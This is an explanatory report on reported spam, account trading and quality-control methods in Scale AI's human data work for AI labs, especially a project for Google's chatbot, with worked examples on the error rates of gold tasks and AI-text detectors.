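# Reported quality-control and confidentiality failures in Scale AI's data work for AI labs

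## Scale AI, its contributors and the data it sold to AI labs

Scale AI, a company in San Francisco, sells human-made training data to AI developers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have bought from it. Freelancers make most of the data by writing answers for chatbots to imitate, judging the answers chatbots produce and correcting mistakes. Scale calls these freelancers contributors, although some of its documents say "taskers". A company that recruits contributors and sells their work is a vendor, and an AI developer that buys the work is a client lab.

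In June 2025, the magazine Inc. reported that contributors had flooded a project for Google's chatbot with spam, which here means work that people submit for pay without doing the task. The same month, Business Insider found that anyone with the right web address could open confidential client documents. Both stories concern an arrangement in which a lab gives a vendor its instructions and answers from a model still in training. The vendor shows them to a very large number of freelancers, and the lab trains on the work they return.

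### From street photographs to chatbots

Alexandr Wang, then a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016. Its first workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs, so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them. General Motors and Toyota became customers. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, compares the service to a more tailored version of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older marketplace for small online jobs.

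Scale later began supplying data for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to train a language model on human judgments of machine-written text, used judgments that OpenAI researchers bought from Scale. Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, from late 2024, gives a later date for Scale's work with OpenAI on chatbot training, about three years before the article. Scale's revenue rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Jeans and Cai, in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, put its annualized revenue at about $250 million in early 2022 and $750 million in late 2023, and they attribute the growth to AI companies' demand for human feedback on language models.

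Contributors work through two platforms that Scale owns, Remotasks and Outlier. Remotasks is older and, by late 2024, was the smaller of the two. Its freelancers were mostly non-American and still worked mainly on images and self-driving cars. Many of its workers earn only dollars per day, according to Perrigo (2025), in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*. According to Outlier, Scale set it up when demand for chatbot data took off in 2023. Outlier recruits openly for subject knowledge in fields from nuclear physics to law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* follows a man in Brighton who was about to begin a doctorate in literature when he found the platform through an online advertisement in December 2024. Contributors often do not know whose chatbot they are working on, because Scale reportedly gives its big clients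 code names.

### The path of a task

A purchase begins with a contract and a set of instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chatbots with human ratings, puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000 and the typical delivery period at six weeks. The lab and vendor agree on the instructions before work starts, and examples convey much of what the lab wants. For the 2019 experiments, the researchers sent Scale written instructions and about 100 sample comparisons of their own. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a chatbot model that Meta released openly, Meta's researchers describe writing one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety. For safety, they told people to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to provoke a harmful answer.

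OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork, to make the data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful output. OpenAI's researchers trained the people they picked, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. A lab can hardly do this for the tens of thousands of people Outlier was paying by 2024, so with a workforce that large it depends on the vendor to select, train and supervise them.

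The contributor opens the task in a browser. In the version that Meta used for Llama 2, the contributor writes a prompt, reads two answers from the model and picks the better one according to the guidelines. Other tasks take longer because the contributor writes an ideal answer from scratch or rewrites a poor one. A reviewer, often a more experienced contributor, approves the submission or sends it back.

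Approved work goes to the lab in batches, often one a week. According to the textbook, a lab can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, so buyers plan for some waste and may not be alarmed by a bad first delivery. As Meta's team trained better versions of its chatbot, the chatbot's answers changed, and comparisons of older answers became a less reliable guide to the current model. A lab that loses a batch to spam therefore cannot fully make up for it with older data.

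The lab's next step depends on what the batch contains. Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. The lab uses them to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The lab runs the reward model on many pairs of answers from the preference data and adjusts it until the answer the person chose tends to get the higher score. The training doesn't include the person's reasons, so the reward model picks up whatever patterns separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The lab relies on those patterns to hold for answers that no person has judged.

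Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step in which those scores shape the chatbot. The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure changes the chatbot slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The lab repeats this many times, far more often than it could ask a person. *Llama 2* says the reward model can "automate preference decisions", and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats it as a proxy for human preference that supplies the training signal. A rating therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model. If enough wrong ratings skew the reward model, the skew applies to every answer it scores afterwards, including answers to prompts that no contributor ever saw.

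The lab uses written answers more directly, training the chatbot to reproduce them word by word when given the matching prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT team called these answers "demonstrations" and the ratings "comparisons".

### How spam differs in ratings and in written answers

If a contributor submits gibberish, false statements or text pasted from another chatbot, and the reviewer lets it through, the client's chatbot is trained to produce that text. Anyone at the lab who opens the file will notice gibberish, but catching a fluent falsehood takes subject knowledge, and pasted chatbot text may read better than what an honest contributor writes in the same time.

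A spam rating, made without studying the answers, looks the same as a careful one because the record holds only a prompt, two answers and a mark next to one of them. A random click matches the careful choice about half the time, so if one rating in ten is a random click, about one in twenty will mark the wrong answer.

Such clicks are even harder to detect because honest raters also disagree. In the 2019 paper, the researchers tested themselves on choosing the best of four short texts and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They had designed the task and were trying to be consistent. One odd rating, or even ten, is therefore weak evidence that a contributor was cheating.

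The new text from a rewriting task can be used as a demonstration, and the old and new versions together can be used as a comparison in which the rewrite is marked as better. A spam rewrite that the reviewer misses could therefore train the chatbot to produce bad text and train the reward model to score it above the original.

Scale sold testing as well as training data, and its experts examined the latest versions of clients' models, according to Fast Company Middle East. The 2019 paper had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of Scale workers whose judgments had trained it. High marks from those workers show that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgments captured what the researchers wanted. A lab that suspects spam in its training data therefore needs someone else to evaluate the model.

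### How many contributors

Published counts of Scale's workforce differ widely. Business Insider reported "at least 240,000" contributors in June 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), Reuters reported on 27 October 2026 that more than 900,000 freelancers perform tasks on Outlier. Reuters was covering complaints by the European privacy group noyb, which accuses Scale of illegally monitoring those freelancers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) used the same number that day.

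The two figures may not count the same thing, so they don't show that the workforce nearly quadrupled in sixteen months. The larger one probably comes from the company, since it matches a number on the website of Outlier, which advertises more than 900,000 "verified" experts in 52 countries and more than $600 million in payments. Verification checks a person's identity or knowledge, and someone can pass it without completing a task. Many of the 900,000 have probably done little or no paid work. The $600 million comes to about $670 for each of them, but in November 2024 Outlier reported that "tens of thousands" of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year, or at least $2,000 each.

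Scale AI advertises "millions of experts" in more than 120 countries on a 2026 sales page. In a separate article, it cites an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that data annotation across the American industry, including Scale's competitors, supported nearly 200,000 flexible earning opportunities in 2024. Nobody outside the company has published a count of the people active on a given project in a given month, which would be the most useful number for judging how much spam a reviewer had to face.

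Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) puts Scale's staff at roughly 1,500 in June 2025. Even with 240,000 contributors, the lowest of the recent totals, Scale had only one employee for every 160 contributors. Most of those employees had work other than reading submissions, so checking had to fall largely to software and other contributors.

### Meta's stake and the order of events

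Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, which valued the company at more than $29 billion. Wang left to join Meta's new "superintelligence" team but kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive. Scale stayed independent and said the deal would substantially expand its commercial relationship with Meta.

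Axios reported that Meta paid in cash and that its shares carry no vote. Meta's quarterly report to investors, in a copy on the financial data site Equibles, confirms that the shares are non-voting. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment, using an accounting method for stakes that bring no significant influence over a company's operations. This did not resolve the problem for Scale's other clients, who had given Scale their instructions and samples of their models' output. A direct competitor now owned almost half of the company. Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) reports that Droege tried to settle the matter in an interview on 1 July by saying that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access to anything.

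| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Wang and Guo start Scale. |
| 2019 | OpenAI researchers publish work that uses comparisons from Scale. Meta becomes a customer. |
| 2023 | Scale sets up Outlier. |
| 2023 and 2024 | Contributors submit spam in Bulba, Scale's code name for its work on Google's chatbot Bard, later Gemini. |
| 12 June 2025 | Meta announces its purchase of 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. |
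| June 2025 | Inc. reports the spam, and Business Insider reports the open client documents. |
| 27 October 2026 | Noyb files its complaints over the monitoring of Outlier's freelancers. |

The spam occurred one to two years before it became public. Meta owned no part of Scale at the time, and any spam that got through the checks had reached Google long before the public knew. Meta's purchase and the two reports came in the same month, so it is hard to say how much each drove clients away from Scale that summer.

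## How spam entered the work for Google's chatbot

Blum's *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (2025), an investigation for Inc. that draws on internal Scale documents and unnamed former workers, describes spam in a program called Bulba Experts. Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts in the relevant fields to help train Google's chatbot. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which retells the investigation for the news site Futurism, quotes the documents' description of the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

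All of these are written work. The description leaves out careless ratings, which are harder to spot, so Scale's staff may have been counting mainly the spam they could see. "Incorrect information" can also describe the work of people who try hard but lack the required knowledge, so some of what Scale's staff called spam may have been honest work by people who should never have been on the project.

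Landymore dates the spam to 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, but those dates are more than 12 months apart. AllMind AI's investor summary of the Inc. article gives the same dates but no number of months. The spam may have lasted for 11 months within that period, or one of the figures may be wrong. It is safer to say only that the spam occurred between March 2023 and April 2024.

### From sign-up to payment

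The trouble began at recruitment. A former queue manager for Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever". The manager said that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody verified that contributors had them, and that many contributors were not native English speakers. A former contributor said that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". *AI Management* (Arnold, 2025), published on a technology blog, reproduces another passage from Inc. in which the former contributor said that Scale had no authentication "at the beginning".

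These complaints concern three different checks. A background check looks into a person's history, degree verification means confirming the degree with the university or at least looking at the certificate, and authentication confirms that the person logging in is the account holder. For a program of experts, the missing degree check probably did the most harm to quality, because it let in people who could not do the work even if they tried. The missing authentication mattered more for deliberate spam, because Scale could not be sure whom it had removed. The words "at the beginning" also suggest that Scale introduced some form of authentication later. The two former workers, one of whom did the tasks while the other approved them, describe the same weakness, though neither could have seen all of Scale's recruitment.

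Scale's Allocations team then decided which contributors went to which project. The former queue manager recalled that this team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that the newcomers spammed every task. A vendor can limit the damage from poor recruitment at this stage by giving new contributors a few trial tasks and assigning more only after a reviewer has read their work. Moving hundreds of untested people onto a project at once removes that protection.

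If each of the 800 submitted ten tasks a day and a reviewer needed five minutes to read each task, the group would create about 670 hours of reading a day, or full-time work for more than 80 reviewers. The real pace on Bulba is unknown, and the number 800 comes from one person's memory. It may also refer to accounts rather than people, since one person can run several.

The former queue manager said spammers "could get away with just totally submitting garbage" because Scale had too few people to track them down. To track down a spammer, a reviewer has to connect a bad answer to an account, look through the account's other submissions and get someone with the authority to remove it. A reviewer with a long queue can reject the answer and skip those steps, which leaves the contributor free to take another task. Scale also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect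 text from ChatGPT. This could at best help catch pasted text, not false statements that a person had typed.

Many of the spammers kept their earnings. Former contractors told Inc. that catching them all had become almost impossible and that Scale often paid for complete nonsense. Remotasks paid by the task, according to CBS News, which interviewed workers in Kenya for *60 Minutes*. This rewards speed. If an honest answer takes 30 minutes and a pasted one takes three, the person who pastes earns ten times as much per hour, and still earns five times as much if reviewers reject half of the pasted answers without pay. To make spam less profitable than honest work in this example, reviewers would have to reject more than nine in ten pasted answers or remove the contributor early.

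The workers in Kenya had the opposite complaint. Ephantus Kanyugi told CBS News that the company would close an account the day before payday and say that the worker had violated a policy. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Kanyugi's complaint and the complaint about paid spammers can both be true, because a company that cannot reliably tell spam from honest work will pay some spammers and refuse to pay some honest workers.

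According to Inc., some of the people Scale caught and removed came back by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a person's location by sending their internet traffic through a computer somewhere else. Because a VPN hides only location, they would still have needed new accounts, and a VPN alone would not have been enough if Scale had required a fresh identity document for each one. Their easy return therefore fits the former contributor's memory that Scale had no authentication at first.

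Scale was still building up the management of this workforce in 2024. Outlier announced its first general manager in November of that year, about seven months after the period in Inc.'s documents. The same year, Scale advertised for a *Head of Contributor Quality* to make contributors "as effective as possible", and called the post one of its most critical leadership roles in operations. The timing is consistent with Scale hiring contributors faster than it could supervise them, but it does not prove that nobody was responsible for quality during Bulba, because other managers may have done both jobs earlier under different titles.

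### Excluding whole countries

Scale's managers also tried to stop spam by excluding contributors from some countries. Inc. found memos and guidelines that told staff to turn away or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, published after Meta's investment, also draws on internal Scale documents. It reports that the company had barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating and had struggled for years with fraudulent accounts, duplicate accounts and VPN misuse. The two outlets may have seen some of the same documents, but the exclusions are still among the better-supported parts of the story because the evidence doesn't depend on a former worker's memory.

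A vendor that can identify individual spammers has little reason to exclude a whole country, because it can remove the spammers and keep everyone else. Keeping them is valuable when clients want more data than the vendor can produce. Excluding everyone makes sense mainly when the vendor can't tell spammers from honest contributors, or when doing so costs more than the contributors' work is worth. The memos therefore suggest that managers did not trust the checks on individual contributors to catch spammers, at least in those countries.

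Excluding a whole country can shut out many honest contributors. If one contributor in five there submits spam, compared with one in twenty elsewhere, the country's spam rate is four times as high, but excluding it removes four honest people for every spammer. Nobody has published spam rates by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the differences that Scale's managers saw were large, small or partly a result of where they looked.

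Excluding a country also works worst against the people it is meant to stop, because a contributor in Nairobi who is willing to cheat can use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere and keep working, while an honest one loses the work. After the exclusion, everyone still working from Kenya has hidden their location, and Scale counts them in its own figures as residents of another country.

Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, near the end of the Bulba period, and locked its workers there out of their accounts. CBS News reports that workers were starting to complain publicly at the time, and it does not present the closure as a response to spam. The closure left many Kenyans who knew how to do this work with no legitimate way to do it for Scale.

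### How people buy and rent accounts

Some of them went on working through other people's accounts. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers investigated the trade in accounts for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* by joining Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names. They attribute the trade to differences in pay. Outlier recruits around the world and pays at each country's customary rates, so an hour of the same work earns far more through an account registered in the United States or Europe than through one registered in Kenya or India.

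A contributor opens an account with a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, supplies an identity document and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Sellers describe the account as "ready to task" once the platform has verified all this. A buyer pays once and takes over the login. Some owners instead rent out their accounts, letting someone else do the work and splitting the pay. When the investigators posed as a Romanian account owner offering workers 40% of the earnings, six people from Kenya responded. On an account that pays $35 an hour, the rate one seller quoted, the worker would get $14 an hour and the owner $21.

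A man with a Kenyan phone number showed the investigators how to create an account in someone else's name. To open an Outlier account in Spain, he asked a supposed Spanish resident for an address and phone number. He then connected through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from a private home and attracts less suspicion than a commercial VPN, whose internet addresses platforms can often recognize. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for a photo of the resident's identity document, and the investigators stopped there. The man said he obtained ten false accounts a day this way, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

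Nearly all the accounts that AlgorithmWatch describes in detail were on Outlier:

| Offer or contact | Account | What the investigators saw |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer of a WhatsApp group | "Verified" Outlier accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines | Only the organizer's claim |
| Man with a Kenyan number, seeking a Spanish resident's details | New Outlier account in Spain | Outlier's text message and its request for photo identification |
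| Seller who asked for $70, then $30, then another $50 | Outlier account said to pay $35 an hour | No account, after they had paid $100 |
| Seller in India who asked for $25 | Outlier account in India | Only the offer |
| Kenyan worker who kept half the pay | Account in Canada, which he described as Outlier work | The account, which he had used the week before |
| Worker in Nairobi with mathematical skills | Outlier account in Italy | Images with dates, project names and the address of an Italian proxy |
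| Manager of a team in Kenya | 40 Outlier accounts, all blocked | Only the manager's claim |

The link to Remotasks is weaker. The WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members was called "Remotask Accounts", but AlgorithmWatch found no sign of an official connection. The manager of the Kenyan team also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which the investigators thought unlikely because the platform had already left Kenya. Other sellers offered accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, so the trade is a problem for the industry, not only for Scale.

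Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold real or fake accounts for AI training work. Meta, which owns Facebook and almost half of Scale, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the outlet pointed them out. The number of groups does not show how many working accounts were sold. AlgorithmWatch tried to buy an account but never received one, and some sellers may make most of their money by cheating buyers.

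A check at sign-up cannot stop this trade, because even an accurate check confirms only who opened the account. In a rental, a resident of Canada opens an account with a genuine identity document and then gives the password to someone in Kenya, which the original check cannot detect. Similarly, if the platform verifies that the account owner has a physics degree, the client lab may still get its physics answers from someone whose education nobody has examined.

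The trade in accounts also weakens the threat of removal. One seller eventually demanded $150 for an account, a little over four hours' pay at $35 an hour. A spammer who earns that much before a reviewer notices can afford to lose the account and buy another. Honest contributors have more to lose because they have only one identity and usually cannot come back.

People who use someone else's account do not necessarily submit spam, however. The worker on the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that people kept their accounts by doing good work, and that many lost theirs by submitting poor answers. He said he was experienced in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and the man in Nairobi described himself as a specialist in mathematical problems. Some people on rented accounts may do better work than the owners would. But the vendor can no longer connect the quality of the work to the person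 who did it, or keep that person out after removing the account. The client lab is also showing its instructions and its model's answers to someone whom neither it nor the vendor can identify.

AlgorithmWatch ran its tests after Remotasks had left Kenya, so the tests cannot show how many traded accounts people used on Bulba. The evidence for the earlier period is that removed spammers returned using VPNs, and that Business Insider found in Scale's documents that duplicate accounts had long been a problem. The tests are better evidence of what happened once a platform began to require identity documents. People who had needed only a VPN now needed someone else's documents, and a market developed to supply them.

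Outlier was becoming stricter by the time of the investigation. The manager of the Kenyan team could not work out why Outlier kept marking his accounts as fraudulent, and he was sure his proxies were not to blame. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said it had started banning many more people and was investigating the groups on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work and that it also looks for fraud in how people behave on the platform.

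By October 2026, contributors had to submit identity documents and a video of their face to the verification company Persona, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Reuters report on noyb's complaints. The complaints call these checks invasive and say that Outlier repeats them without explanation. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, and that regulators have not found that Scale broke the law.

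Repeated face checks address the weakness of a single check at sign-up, because someone who has bought an account cannot easily produce the original owner's face a month later. Rentals are harder to stop, because the owner earns at least half the money and has a strong incentive to appear on camera when the platform asks. Each extra check also makes all honest contributors give up more personal data.

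### Scale's denial and the missing spam rate

Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne disputed Inc.'s story as a whole, saying that it contained too many inaccuracies to keep track of and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". In the statement Inc. printed, Osborne did not identify any of the inaccuracies or deny that contributors submitted spam. The disagreement is about how much of it reached Google.

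The documents partly support Scale on this point. The instruction to use ZeroGPT and the memos on removing contributors show that the company knew about the spam while the project was running and was trying to stop it. They do not show how well those efforts worked. Having many safeguards does not prove that they were effective, because a company may keep adding new ones after the old ones fail.

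The former workers' testimony counts against Scale, but it isn't conclusive. The queue manager approved work and was in a good position to know that spam got through review, but would not necessarily know whether Scale removed more of it before sending a batch to Google. Payment is also an imperfect sign of delivery, because a vendor can pay for an answer on approval and discard it in a later check. Arnold advises caution about relying on people who have left a large company. Former workers may hold a grudge, and they remember the worst days most clearly. But they have less to fear from speaking openly than current workers do, and what they told Inc. about weak identity checks matches what Business Insider found in Scale's documents.

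Neither Scale nor Google has published a spam rate for Bulba, which could mean either the share of spam in what contributors submitted or the share in what Google received. The second also depends on how much spam reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers approved all the honest work. If 30% of submissions were spam and reviewers caught 90% of it, about 4% of the delivered data would be spam. On a more typical project, where 5% of submissions were spam and reviewers caught half of it, the delivered share would be about 2.6%. Heavy spam could therefore leave Google with data not much worse than usual if reviewers caught most of it. If they caught only half of the spam on the first project, the delivered share would be almost 18%.

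The former workers' accounts make that last case more worrying, because the same flood that raises the amount of spam also leaves reviewers less time for each submission. They are likely to catch a smaller share of the spam when there is more of it. Without figures, it is hard to accept the strongest reading of Scale's statement, that its safeguards removed all spam before anything reached customers. Almost any review process lets some errors through, and this one was short of people. The evidence makes it likely that Google received some spam, but doesn't show how much.

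In the passage that Arnold reproduces, Inc. says only that the episode raises the question of whether workers without the right credentials "muddied" Google's data. Landymore goes further and suggests that spam might help explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. That is a guess, since nothing in Inc.'s findings connects a particular batch of Bulba data to a particular error, and the effect of a given amount of spam on a model depends on what kind of data it was in.

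Arnold puts much of the blame on Google, which chose to rely on Scale and, in his view, then kept its distance from the work. A client lab that requires degrees can ask the vendor for proof of them and test the work it receives. This does not excuse Scale's recruitment, but both companies had a chance to catch the spam before training began.

### Whether Scale accepted low quality

Spam could have got through because Scale was overwhelmed, or because its managers decided that stopping it would cost too much, but it seems more likely that Scale wanted both better data and fast growth, and put growth first when the two conflicted. Some of Inc.'s findings do suggest that managers accepted the spam. Scale paid for nonsense because finding the culprits took too long, and it sent contributors to an expert program without verifying their degrees, although this second finding supports the explanation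 only if managers knew about it. But Scale also excluded whole countries to reduce the spam, which meant giving up part of its workforce, and managers who were content with low quality would have had little reason to do that. The documents and interviews do not show who chose to put growth first, or whether anyone ever made that choice openly.

Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a competing vendor of training data, said that Scale had lost its focus on the product. Scale responded in Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* that its "data quality metrics are at record highs". The response concerns the period after Meta's investment, not the Bulba years, and it could be true even if everything Inc. reported is also true. Record highs are easier to reach from a low starting point, and outsiders cannot judge the claim without knowing what Scale measures.

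Foody has a conflict of interest, since Mercor gains if AI labs doubt Scale's data. *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* (Bort, 2025) reports that Scale has also sued Mercor, alleging that a salesperson whom Mercor hired stole more than 100 confidential documents. But Scale did have trouble with its workforce in the months after Meta's investment. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that contributors were complaining about lower pay, less work and long, unpaid onboarding for new projects, and that many were leaving.

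Foody says quality depends on treating and paying people well. Mercor reported average pay of $95 an hour, against roughly $30 at rivals such as Scale. Higher pay probably attracts more qualified people and gives them more reason to protect their accounts, but it also makes those accounts more valuable to anyone who wants to buy or rent one. The sellers AlgorithmWatch met asked more for high-paying accounts than for the $25 Indian account. A vendor that raises its rates without knowing who is doing the work may therefore attract more impostors as well as more experts.

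## How the vendor looked for spam, and whom it caught by mistake

Scale's spokesperson defended the company's safeguards but did not explain how they worked. Vendors typically look for spam by testing people before and during the work, having others review or repeat it, running text through AI-writing detectors, and monitoring contributors' identities and screens. All of these methods also flag some honest people, and with hundreds of thousands of contributors, even a low error rate means that many of them lose their work.

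### Entry tests and gold tasks

In an entry test, a new contributor answers sample questions or completes trial tasks before getting paid work. This catches people who lack the knowledge or the English for a project. It does little against people who can do the work but don't intend to, because they can try hard on the test and stop afterwards. Candidates can also get answers from a friend, an earlier candidate or a chatbot, and someone who buys an account doesn't have to take the test because the seller already passed it.

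Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers both Outlier and Remotasks, allows the company to check contributors' skills with video or audio recordings, at sign-up and regularly afterwards. Being on camera makes it harder for contributors to have a chatbot or a friend answer for them. But the policy took effect in September 2025, about 17 months after the Bulba period ended, so it does not show how Scale tested the supposed experts who worked for Google.

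Gold tasks have known answers, and the vendor mixes them in with other tasks. Contributors can't tell which tasks are gold, so they have to make an effort on all of them. The method suits ratings, where an answer is right or wrong, but someone has to read and judge written work, because two good answers to the same prompt can look completely different.

Contributors who compare notes can learn to recognize gold tasks that the vendor uses too often. Someone who asks a chatbot to make every choice may also pass gold tasks, since these need an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and tasks with such answers are often easy.

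Gold tasks also catch some honest people. Suppose a vendor gives each contributor ten gold tasks with two choices each and removes anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5.5% chance of passing. An honest contributor who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance, so the vendor would remove about 7% of such contributors.

In a pool of 10,000 people with 1,000 clickers, the vendor removes about 945 clickers and 632 honest contributors. The test is much harder on clickers than on honest people, yet 40% of those it removes are honest, because there are nine times as many honest people to make mistakes about. The result changes a good deal with the pass mark, the length of the test and the people who take it:

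| Test and pool of 10,000 people | Clickers removed | Honest people removed | Honest share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 to pass, 1,000 clickers | 945 | 632 | 40% |
| 7 of 10 to pass, 1,000 clickers | 828 | 115 | 12% |
| 15 of 20 to pass, 1,000 clickers | 979 | 101 | 9% |
| 8 of 10 to pass, 100 clickers | 95 | 695 | 88% |
| 8 of 10 to pass, 1,000 clickers, honest people right 80% of the time | 945 | 2,900 | 75% |

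A longer test catches more clickers and removes fewer honest people, but the vendor has to pay for twice as many answers that it cannot sell. Lowering the pass mark to seven spares most of the honest people but leaves 172 clickers in the pool instead of 55. A strict test makes sense when spam is common, but when clickers are rare, nearly everyone it removes is honest, so it does more harm than good.

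The last row is probably the most realistic for difficult ratings, on which honest people often disagree. Repeating a test also increases the number of honest people who fail at least once. An honest contributor who is right 90% of the time and takes the ten-question test once a month has a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten months.

### Nearly 1,000 mistaken bans

The Scale documents that Business Insider could open in June 2025 included spreadsheets about individual contributors. One was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". A third listed nearly 1,000 people who had been "mistakenly banned".

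The third list is the best evidence that Scale's methods caught honest people, because it records the company's own conclusion rather than the claims of people who lost accounts. The list also counts in Scale's favor, because it shows that someone there reviewed the bans and admitted errors. The true number of mistakes may be higher, since people who didn't complain were less likely to have their bans reviewed.

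The list doesn't give an error rate, because the total number of bans is unknown. A thousand mistakes would be 40% of the total, as in the example above, if Scale had banned 2,500 people, but only 2% if it had banned 50,000. It is also unclear whether these people had failed a test. A single faulty software rule could have locked them all out on the same day.

"Move all cheating taskers" suggests that staff dealt with suspects in groups. That saves time when, as the former queue manager described, there are too few people to track down spammers one by one. It also means that an honest contributor listed by mistake is removed with everyone else, and nobody reviews the case unless the contributor protests.

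### Reviewers and duplicate ratings

A reviewer who reads a submission can catch gibberish, ignored instructions and obvious mistakes. Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same things. If 30 of every 100 spam answers are fluent falsehoods that only a specialist would recognize, all 30 will get past any number of reviewers who aren't specialists.

Reviewers may also cut corners by handing their work to a chatbot, which leaves the contractors' work without a real second check. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, describes rules for people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. They may not use AI to review or to write feedback, and the rules also ban AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly.

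To find spam in ratings, a vendor can give the same pair of answers to several people and see who keeps disagreeing with the rest. If honest contributors are right 90% of the time, two of them will agree on about 82% of pairs, because they are usually both right and occasionally both wrong. Someone who clicks at random agrees with an honest contributor on 50%. The difference shows up after a few dozen shared pairs, but each extra rating costs as much as the first.

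Using duplicate ratings to find spam depends on most contributors being honest. If half the people on a project click at random, an honest contributor's average agreement with the others drops to 66%, which is much closer to the clickers' 50%. One person with several accounts can also make those accounts agree with one another. On difficult pairs, where honest people agree less often, the vendor may remove the few who noticed something the others overlooked.

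One contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Picking the worst answer does more harm per rating than choosing at random, but it is easier to detect. Someone who can recognize the better of two answers 90% of the time and always picks the other will agree with equally accurate honest contributors on only 18% of pairs.

Press reports about Bulba concern reviewers. It is unclear how much Scale relied on gold tasks or duplicate ratings there, or what score a contributor needed to stay.

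### Detectors of AI-written text

Scale advised its supervisors to use ZeroGPT because, according to Landymore, spammers were submitting so much AI-generated text. ZeroGPT's error rate on Scale's contributors is unknown, but researchers have tested many similar tools.

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, and rate predictable text as more likely to be AI-generated because language models tend to choose likely words. People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing predictable too. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a research review, describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for a language exam. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the seven rarely misjudged texts by native speakers. Scale gave its advice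 in the same period, to supervisors whose contributors often weren't native speakers.

The best detectors have improved a great deal since then, but detectors still vary widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. It measured false alarms on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which chatbots are very unlikely to have written. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, while Log-rank flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false alarm rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but cut MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

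Commercial detectors have rarely flagged human writing by mistake in other recent tests. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on essays by applicants to an American master's program. It flagged virtually none of those from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, neither GPTZero nor its competitor Pangram flagged any of 200 human-written texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period before chatbots were common.

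| Detector | Human-written texts in the test | Wrongly flagged | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Web pages | 2 of 20,100 | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
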